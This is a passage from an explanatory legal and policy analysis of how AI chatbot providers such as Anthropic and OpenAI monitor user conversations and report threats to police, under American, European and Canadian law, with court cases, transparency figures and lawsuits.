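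However, OpenAI was describing what its staff do, while a privacy policy sets out what a company reserves the right to do. Anthropic's reviewers may well apply a stricter test than the policy requires, but users can't know that without a published test.

Anthropic also promises not to disclose user information in response to a government request without valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, except in emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this promise is stronger than the policy and that, under pressure, the company will follow the policy, because the policy is the binding text.

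The promise covers requests from governments, while the policy also covers Anthropic's own reports, so the two documents do not quite contradict each other. The result is still odd for a user, because Anthropic will normally insist on legal process if a detective asks for a chat, but may send the detective the same chat without being asked if an Anthropic reviewer reads it and thinks it shows a serious danger.

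The promise to notify users has the same gap. Anthropic says it tells people when a government requests their data, unless the law forbids it or an exception applies, such as when a child is at risk. It makes no similar promise to people it reports on its own initiative.

### The Florida arrest

A 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she wrote that she had got a new gun. The times come from *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). According to investigators, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them because of their severity and reported them to the police.

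Deputies detained her at home without incident. On 30 September, prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November.

This was live monitoring followed by a police referral. Only four days passed between the first message and the charge, so even the shortest retention window in the table would have been long enough. The case therefore doesn't support keeping conversations for months. It might if reviewers had used much older chats to judge how serious she was, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they did.

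The case fits OpenAI's threshold about as well as Anthropic's, because the woman named a target and then mentioned a weapon. Her intent is harder to judge. If she believed nobody would read the messages, they may have been closer to a violent fantasy than a threat. The reviewers could not ask her what she meant, and the second message gave them a good reason not to wait.

### Reports to the San Francisco police

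The earlier San Francisco referral mentioned in news stories about the Florida arrest was one of several. Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which summarises police records obtained by the *San Francisco Standard*. In five of these cases, the person had made the threat to Claude or to the company's customer support. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses.

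In the best-known case, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and contacted the police the following Tuesday. The man later told the *Standard* that he had been joking and was embarrassed. According to Brinsa, the police had not arrested or charged him as of 4 September.

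In July, another user told Claude that they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters with plastic explosives that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the threat the next day. The company's analyst told police that he didn't consider it credible, partly because nothing had happened. The offices were also closed that week.

In the third case, the threat assessment drew on information from outside the chat. In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund and could not reach a human agent wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence, and judged the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later said that the company "did what it was supposed to do" and that he still had his account.

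These cases are hard to explain by a single reporting threshold. Anthropic reported the July user despite its analyst's doubts, and the employee who reported the August threat said he wanted a record of it and was not worried for his own safety. A report made mainly for the record is hard to describe as necessary to prevent serious harm, and would probably fail OpenAI's published test of an imminent and credible risk.

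There is a reasonable case for reporting anyway. Brinsa notes that, days after the August messages, security guards in Anthropic's lobby reportedly stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. A company that has received several threats can't be certain which are jokes, and the police may know something about a user that the company doesn't.

But Anthropic was also the target in all of these cases. Its staff were choosing between protecting a customer's privacy and protecting their own colleagues, so they were unlikely to be neutral. It would help to know whether the company reports equally doubtful threats against other workplaces. The Florida case shows that it reports threats against others, but that threat was much more specific than the one in July.

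What a provider sends with a referral also seems to vary. According to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show San Francisco police the messages in one case, citing internal policy. The magazine objected that the company had reported someone for what they wrote and then withheld the evidence. The refusal may have protected the user's privacy, but it left the police relying on the company's description. In the July case, by contrast, the police report quotes the user's words. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule on how much of a conversation should accompany a referral.

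None of the San Francisco cases clearly involved a retrospective search. In *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, Downing (2026) counted the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, so these reports are no longer isolated events. They still provide very little evidence about the value of keeping old chats.

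### What transparency reports count

Providers publish detailed figures about government requests. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two legal demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and supplied data in response to both. It received another 20 demands for information such as names and email addresses, covering 55 accounts, and supplied data in response to seven. Governments made seven requests to preserve data and no emergency requests.

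National security requests are much harder to interpret because Anthropic reports them after a year's delay and in broad ranges. Its figure for 2024 is 0 to 99, which could mean no requests that year or nearly two a week.

The figures for child sexual abuse material are more precise. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against known illegal images, and another 13% came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 reports concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming, which people can usually recognise only by understanding the conversation. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the previous six months, but the two totals are not directly comparable because one report can contain several pieces.

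Enforcement can change quickly, as Anthropic's figures on appeals show. Between July and December 2025, the company received 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned 1,700, or about one for every 31 appeals. In the next six months, appeals rose more than sevenfold, and the share that succeeded roughly tripled.

Anthropic's transparency page does not include the number of police referrals over threats. The public knows about most of the San Francisco reports only because a newspaper obtained police records. OpenAI does publish a total, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026.

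By comparison, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data in the whole first half of the year. The periods differ, and one request can cover several accounts, but OpenAI seems to volunteer cases to the police more often than governments demand conversations from it. The warrant requirement therefore covers only some of the disclosures to police, probably a minority. For the rest, the provider's own staff decide whether the evidence is good enough.

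## May a provider search on its own initiative and tell the police?

American law mostly lets a provider's staff decide whether to search stored conversations and tell the police. It hardly restricts their reading of what the company stores, though it may limit whom they can tell. European law restricts the reading as well, and Canadian law falls somewhere in between.

### Reading what the company stores

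The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind. Section 2701 makes it an offence to access stored communications without authorisation, but section 2701(c) exempts conduct authorised by the service provider. OpenAI can therefore authorise a search of its own servers, whether staff are looking for one arson suspect or running a classifier over every user's chats. It must still keep its privacy promises, because regulators can act against companies that mislead customers about privacy.

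Microsoft used this freedom in 2012. An employee, Alex Kibkalo, had leaked unreleased Windows code to a French blogger who used Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service. The blogger sent a sample to an outsider, who alerted Microsoft. Without involving a judge, company lawyers approved a search of the blogger's account, and investigators found messages from Kibkalo. The search became public in March 2014, when American prosecutors charged Kibkalo, who later received a three-month prison sentence.

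Microsoft replied that its terms of service allowed the search and that courts do not issue orders for a company to search itself. It promised to have an outside former judge check the evidence before any future search of this kind and to publish the number of searches. About a week later, its general counsel, Brad Smith, said that if Microsoft suspected someone of using its services to trade in property stolen from the company, it would go to the police and not read the customer's private content itself.

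Microsoft's search worked and was probably legal, but Microsoft was both the victim and the investigator, and it decided for itself whether the evidence justified reading a customer's email. Anthropic was in a similar position when it reported threats against its own staff, although a threat to shoot someone leaves less time to wait for a warrant than a software leak does.

### Does the SCA cover a chatbot?

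Section 2702 of the SCA restricts providers from disclosing the contents of communications, including to the police, unless an exception applies. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Congress wrote these categories in 1986 without services that reply to their users in mind.

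Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the SCA covers chatbots. For over 20 years, courts have treated the data that a browser exchanges with a website as electronic communications, even though there is only a computer at the other end. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. A prompt seems no different, and the model's answer also reveals what the communication was about. Federal agents seeking a ChatGPT user's data relied on the SCA in their warrant application, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied the wording from their usual form. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the SCA probably covers many chatbots.

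By contrast, a California appeal court held in Snap v. Superior Court (2024) that Snap and Meta fell outside the SCA because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The case arose when a man charged with murdering his brother sought social media records for his defence. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that trains models on its users' chats. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending.

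OpenAI cited the SCA when it asked a federal court to seal the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversations. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that the company could not itself consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Because the ruling rests on OpenAI's failure to prove its case, another court could still decide that the Act applies.

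If section 2702 doesn't apply, providers have more freedom to report users. What they may tell the police would then depend mainly on state law and on their own terms and promises.

### When the SCA lets a provider tell the police

If the SCA does apply, the provider needs one of its exceptions. The table applies the main ones to the arson suspect's January chats.

| Exception | What it requires | The arson suspect |
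|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A good-faith belief that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Could fit before a fire in an occupied building, but hardly after his arrest |
| Crime found by chance | The provider obtained the contents inadvertently, and they appear to concern a crime | Doubtful if staff searched for his name |
| The provider's own rights or property | Disclosure is necessary to protect them | Only if he was planning to burn the provider's building |
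| Consent | The user, or someone the message was meant for, agreed | Depends on the terms he accepted, and on whether the provider counts as a recipient |

The second exception fits a retrospective search badly, because an investigator who runs a pattern search for confessions doesn't obtain them inadvertently, as an engineer might while fixing a fault. If the confession concerns an old murder and nobody is in danger, the emergency exception doesn't fit either. The provider would probably have to rely on consent, and courts disagree about how much a user accepts by clicking through terms of service.

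Judge Corley's remark about consent could therefore matter well beyond the sealing dispute. Unlike an email user, who writes to other people through the provider, a chatbot user writes to the provider's own system. If that makes the provider a recipient of the message, it can itself consent to disclosure, and the SCA would do very little to restrict disclosure by chatbot providers.

Anthropic's policy is broader than the emergency exception because it allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. If a user planned to burn an empty warehouse next winter, Anthropic would need another exception before it could send the chat to the police. It would need an exception even to give an American government body the user's name and email address, though the rules for these records are looser than those for the contents of chats.

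The SCA's emergency exception covers disclosures to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. Read literally, the exception doesn't cover a conversation sent straight to foreign police such as the RCMP. OpenAI sent its report on the Brazilian farmer to the FBI first, which avoids the problem.

None of these exceptions requires a provider to report, so companies set their own thresholds. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 public documents from six American AI companies. Only OpenAI limited police referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and that limit holds only if its safety notice overrides its broader privacy policy. No company said it tells users after reporting them.

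Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral only after a person has judged, from facts in the conversation, that there is a serious risk to life or physical safety. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable. They would make a narrow exception for concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, even if the user has given no date or target. The exception seems a sensible answer to the problem of imminence, although it would not help with a user who has made no visible preparations.

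Cheon and colleagues also distinguish preventing an attack from punishing the user. They propose that a judge review any referred conversation before prosecutors use it to punish the user for the conversation itself. Some laws on threats require that the threat reached another person, or that another person could see it. It is unclear whether words typed only to an AI meet that test, and the woman arrested in Florida had apparently thought of Claude as a diary.

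### Duties to report

Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to this freedom. Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires providers that actually know of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure.

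The same section expressly imposes no duty to monitor users or search for such material, so a provider that never looks will seldom have anything to report, while one that scans every upload will have to file thousands of reports a year. The constitutional rules on searches gave Congress a good reason for this odd arrangement.

State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Many of the new laws concern companionship, children and suicide. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* explains that most laws that mandate a protocol for suicidal users also require companies to publish or report the total number of referrals. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is typical in requiring operators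 to direct suicidal users to crisis services.

A referral to a crisis line is very different from a police referral, because the user decides whether to call. These laws also mostly concern live conversations, so they give a provider little reason to search old ones.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by a private company acting for its own reasons. The police can therefore usually receive what the company found, even though it searched without a warrant. Under the private-search doctrine, they can also repeat the company's search without a warrant, but they generally need one to search further.

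In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to Ackerman's email with a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email unopened to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was part of the government, or at least its agent, and that opening the email went beyond AOL's search. Ackerman still lost, because the courts found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

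The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, went further in United States v. Wilson (2021). Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that its employees had seen before, but nobody at Google had opened Wilson's own files before a police officer did so without a warrant. The court ruled that the officer had gone beyond Google's search and overturned the conviction. Two other federal appeal courts have accepted similar searches, so the result can depend on where the case is heard.

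These rulings give chatbot companies an incentive to have people review chats before reporting them, which intrudes on users' privacy but may make the evidence easier to use in court. If a reviewer reads a threat and sends it to the police, an officer can read the same words without a warrant, but the officer may need one to open six months of unread chats that the company forwarded because a classifier flagged the account. A classifier's score is also weaker evidence than a digital fingerprint, since it only estimates what the text contains.

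All of this assumes that the user has a constitutional right to privacy in the chats. Perkins Coie's panel thought this was unsettled and could depend on how a service is built and how many companies see the data.

A provider can also become an agent of the government. Courts usually ask whether officials knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company was pursuing its own aims or trying to help the police. In United States v. Rosenow (2022), Yahoo investigated accounts linked to the sale of child abuse in the Philippines and reported what it found. Its investigation resembled a lead-based search that follows links between accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook acted privately because they had their own reasons to keep such activity off their services and no law compelled them to search.

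Official pressure could change that answer. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway staff. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment still applied to them because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made plain that it wanted them, and expected to share in the results.

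If Congress ordered AI companies to search every stored conversation for signs of violence, a defendant could make the same argument. A warrantless government search of millions of people would be very hard to defend, and a court might exclude the evidence it produced. The law might then make attackers harder to convict, even if it helped police find them. A duty to report what a provider has already found carries much less of this risk, which is why section 2258A requires providers to report but not to search.

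Private demands from officials are harder to judge. A search of old flagged messages remains private if OpenAI runs it to improve its safeguards, but if OpenAI runs it because a minister has threatened legislation, a defence lawyer could argue that the state was behind it. Canadian courts apply a different test, which is roughly whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. The AI minister's demand that OpenAI review a year of flagged messages could therefore complicate a Canadian prosecution too.

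### The European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider needs a legal basis even to search its own records. The purpose limitation rule also bars it from reusing data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. A provider that stored a chat to show the user their history must therefore justify searching it for crimes, which is easier if it named safety checks as a purpose from the start.

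The most obvious legal basis is legitimate interests, as with sharing between providers. A provider has a strong reason to search if it is trying to keep scammers off its service, but a weaker one if it is looking for crimes unrelated to the service. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network cannot in principle rely on legitimate interests to share data with police to prevent and detect crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business.

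The GDPR's introductory text seems more permissive. It treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, whether in individual cases or in several cases about the same crime. The two can probably be reconciled. A company may report a threat it has come across, but it can't justify collecting and searching everyone's data on the grounds that the police might find it useful. If so, European law is much more favorable to lead-based searches than to pattern searches.

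Sensitive data makes pattern searches even harder to justify. People tell chatbots about their health, religion, politics and sex lives. The GDPR gives this information extra protection, and legitimate interests alone can't justify processing it. In the Meta case, the court held that the extra protection covers a whole collection of data if a company gathers it as a whole and it contains even one sensitive item. A search through millions of conversations would certainly include sensitive items, so the provider would need a further legal ground, such as explicit consent or a specific law.

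The Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. This duty covers past crimes as well as likely future ones, so a convincing confession to an old murder would qualify, whereas OpenAI's published threshold is imminent harm. The Act rules out any general obligation to monitor. It is not settled which parts of a chatbot service count as hosting.

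Temporary EU rules from 2021 let email and messaging services scan voluntarily for child abuse material, despite separate rules on the confidentiality of communications. The temporary rules lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament and the member states failed to agree on an extension. Their lapse matters less for chatbots, because they concerned messages between people and never covered searches for fraud or planned violence.

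*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg among recent cases that began with a chatbot conversation. European police are therefore already acting on reports of such conversations, though much of the law behind those reports remains untested.

### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses probably allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025. A company may give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, present or imminent crime. It may also disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but it must then notify the person the information is about in writing without delay. None of the six companies in Cheon and colleagues' study promises that much notice, and a provider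 that relies on the crime exception does not have to give it.

The law did not require a report. Canada requires internet services to report child abuse material, but it had no similar requirement for threats of violence.

On 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would also regulate chatbots, according to CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026). paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that the bill would give AI companies a duty to act responsibly and set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These protocols could involve anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details.

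British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal government introduced a new privacy bill in the same weeks, according to Karadeglija's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). Parliament is therefore considering both stronger privacy protection and stronger safety duties for the same companies.

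### Sued for silence, sued for prying

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could establish whether an AI company has a duty to warn. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province also sued in October.

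Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) is an advertisement by a law firm seeking clients among the families. It asks whether OpenAI's policy accounted for the risk of not reporting, or only for the risk of reporting too much. It also notes OpenAI's explanation that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Both concerns are reasonable, but they don't show where the threshold for reporting should have been.

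The plaintiffs' closest precedent is probably Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A patient told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no such duty. The comparison with a therapist is imperfect, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no professional relationship with them. A Tarasoff claim is also weaker if the user never identified a victim. But OpenAI's staff had read this user's conversations and thought them serious enough to debate calling the police, which puts the company in a different position from one that merely stored the text.

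An AI company that wins therapist-like confidentiality for its users' conversations may also find it harder to refuse a therapist's duties. Altman has compared conversations with AI to confidential talks with a therapist. But Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), points out that a therapist's confidentiality does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

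Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also defended the chatbot's behaviour, telling the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The figures may show that the safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that OpenAI's records contained many warning signs, which supports the argument that someone should have looked at them.

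The court may never decide whether that argument is right. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia. If OpenAI wins, the main dispute would move to a Canadian court. For now, Judge Corley has ordered most of the disputed court papers released publicly on 8 December, with weapons instructions and the names of living people redacted. She left the full chat logs for further argument. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy.

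Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, may not help OpenAI much. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union says in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that it is unclear whether the law covers chatbots, because a conversation differs from a post. She expects more lawsuits over when companies must report users.

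Companies that read their customers' conversations can also be sued. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 over OpenAI's use of outside reviewers. They allege that OpenAI misled users about their privacy and let other companies' staff read millions of conversations without consent. Rosenow, who lost his criminal appeal, also sued Yahoo and Facebook for investigating his accounts and telling federal agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Rosenow v. Facebook, Inc* (2025) records that a judge dismissed an earlier version of the suit in March 2024 and that Rosenow filed another that May.

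A provider that reports a real emergency is fairly safe if it acts in good faith, because the SCA allows the disclosure and gives a defence to companies that rely on that permission. Reading thousands of harmless conversations in a broad search is riskier, because the users had no part in any emergency and each of them could sue.

Technology companies have so far faced fairly little legal risk for failing to search. In July 2026, Apple defeated another proposed class action by abuse victims who said it had let predators store images on iCloud, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. The judge said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act.

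If the court in the Tumbler Ridge case rules that OpenAI was negligent because its staff had read the account, other providers could reduce their risk by reading fewer conversations. But a ruling that OpenAI was negligent because it should have found the second account would give them a reason to search more.

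## When can police or courts make a provider search or keep conversations?

Police can obtain conversations that a provider hasn't volunteered, and a court can order a provider to keep conversations it has promised to delete. American law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies.

### What American police can demand

Section 2703 of the U.S. Stored Communications Act (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*) gives investigators three main ways to get a user's data. They need stronger grounds to get more revealing information.

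| Instrument | What investigators need | What they could get on the arson suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge's approval in advance | His name, address, session times, network address, and card or bank account number |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other account records, but in practice not the text of his chats |
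| Search warrant | Probable cause, and a judge's approval | His prompts and files, and the model's answers |

The text of the 1986 law sets a weaker requirement than the practice shown in the table. It lets investigators obtain some contents more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order, with notice to the user. In United States v. Warshak (2010), a federal appeal court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large technology companies have since insisted on one. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous than OpenAI's, because xAI's lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants without specifying which is required for conversations. The FBI did get a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

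Investigators can also require a provider to preserve its existing records while they prepare their paperwork. The request doesn't need a judge's approval and lasts 90 days, and investigators can renew it for another 90. Suppose the arson suspect deleted his chats on 1 March and a detective sends a request on 11 March. The chats would normally disappear by the end of the month, but the provider must now keep them until 9 June, or 7 September if the detective renews the request. A request can't recover anything the provider has already deleted, such as the suspect's January prompt if he had used an app built on Google's API.

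Section 2703 doesn't require investigators with a warrant to notify the user, so a suspect may not know about the warrant. It also protects a provider from being sued for obeying a warrant. A provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow a section 2703(d) order if the order covers an unusually large volume of records or would be too burdensome.

Judge Corley's ruling left open whether the SCA covers chatbots. If it doesn't, these steps wouldn't apply, and users would have to rely on the Constitution and on the provider insisting on a warrant.

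### Does the Constitution protect a chat?

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose this protection for information they give to someone else. Under this third-party doctrine, police could get bank records and lists of dialled phone numbers without a warrant. A strict reading of the doctrine would leave every chatbot conversation unprotected, because the user has sent it to a company.

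Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had used section 2703(d) orders to get a suspect's phone location records. The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining a week of these records was a search and that police needed a warrant. The records revealed a great deal about his life, and he had not shared them in the normal sense. They also let police look back at anyone's movements, even if they had not suspected that person at the time. Stored chats let police look back in the same way. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling let a defendant challenge the search of somebody else's property.

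In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history from Google. The Court compared this history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two tests from the decision: how sensitive the data is, and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Conversations about illness and divorce are clearly sensitive. The government could argue that they fail the second test, since a person who asks Claude a question wants Anthropic's system to use it. But someone who asks Google for directions also wants Google to use their location, and the Court said that people don't give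 up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones.

A provider's own searches could weaken its users' protection against government searches. In *Warshak*, the appeals court suggested that customers might lose their expectation of privacy if an email company announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor their messages. AI companies now announce something similar. *Chatrie* makes it harder for the government to argue that such monitoring removes protection, because Google also used location records for its own purposes. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on chatbot conversations.

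### The warrant for an unknown ChatGPT user

In October 2025, a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites for child sexual abuse material. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that the administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and its answers.

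The prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the crimes. One was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The administrator had also shared a poem that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Donald Trump.

The agents asked OpenAI for the user's other conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data. OpenAI sent them an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The agents reportedly identified their suspect from personal details he had mentioned to the undercover agent, so the spreadsheet may mainly have confirmed what they already knew.

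Lawyers disagree about whether this was a reverse warrant. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* says it required a reverse search, because OpenAI had to start with the prompts and work back to an unknown person. Pfefferkorn discusses it alongside reverse warrants but thinks it was properly limited to one user. The warrant covered only an account that had entered one particular prompt and received two particular long answers, so a false match was very unlikely.

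OpenAI has not explained how it found the account, but it presumably had to run software over many users' conversations or an index of them. Nobody needed to read the other conversations, though, and a long answer written for one person identifies an account almost as well as an account number. The warrant therefore combined the strong suspicion of a lead-based search with the technique of a pattern search.

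The same technique would also work with a much less distinctive prompt, which could match hundreds of accounts. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns. Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply this to a prompt that several people typed, and whether prosecutors would look for a judge willing to approve such a request.

### Asking for everyone who typed something

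Google has much more experience of such demands. Police use geofence warrants to find out which phones were near a crime scene, and reverse keyword warrants to find out who searched for a certain phrase. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Geofence warrants eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

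In *Chatrie*, police were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia. Google gave them anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building in the hour around the robbery. Police then narrowed the list, got two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and obtained three names from Google. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

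The best-known keyword case closely resembles the warehouse example. In August 2020, arsonists set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a family. Police had few leads, so they got a warrant for information on people who had searched Google for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to a group of teenagers. In People v. Seymour (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects a person's search history. The court assumed that the warrant was defective, since police had no grounds to suspect any particular user, but it allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith.

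Pennsylvania's highest court was less protective. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), police investigating a rape had asked Google who had looked up the victim before the attack. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, summarises the ruling as holding that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. About six months later, *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument that people give up their privacy by choosing to turn on a Google service. *Kurtz* therefore looks weaker, although a lower court could still decide that searches differ from location data.

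The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid and sent that question back to the appeal court, so there is still no national rule on when police may search a group of people to find one suspect. During the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that police might need probable cause to believe that everyone in the area was either a suspect or a witness. A warrant could meet that test after a bank robbery, because people nearby may have seen something. A warrant for prompts would hardly ever meet it, because asking ChatGPT about accelerants doesn't make someone a witness to a fire.

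The wording of a reverse prompt warrant would also strongly affect how many harmless people it identified. If police asked for everyone who had typed the address of the burned warehouse, they might get the arsonist, a delivery driver and a few employees. If they asked for everyone who had discussed how petrol burns, they would get a huge number of harmless people. The rarity of the crime would again be the problem, but this time the police would have everyone's names.

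### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they worried that it was deleting evidence of how people used ChatGPT with their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted themselves, and most developers' data. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

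OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), an objection filed in June, called the order to preserve user data "sweeping" and "unprecedented". It argued that the court had disregarded hundreds of millions of users' privacy decisions without evidence that this was necessary. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be infringing copyright.

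That inference is plausible for a few users, but most people who delete a chat probably have other reasons. The court ordered the provider to keep everyone's deleted conversations because it couldn't tell in advance which ones would matter.

OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order's effect on a user depended on when she had deleted a chat. If she deleted it on 1 April, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 May, before the 13 May order. If she deleted it on 20 April, it might still have existed on 13 May, and OpenAI would then have had to keep it.

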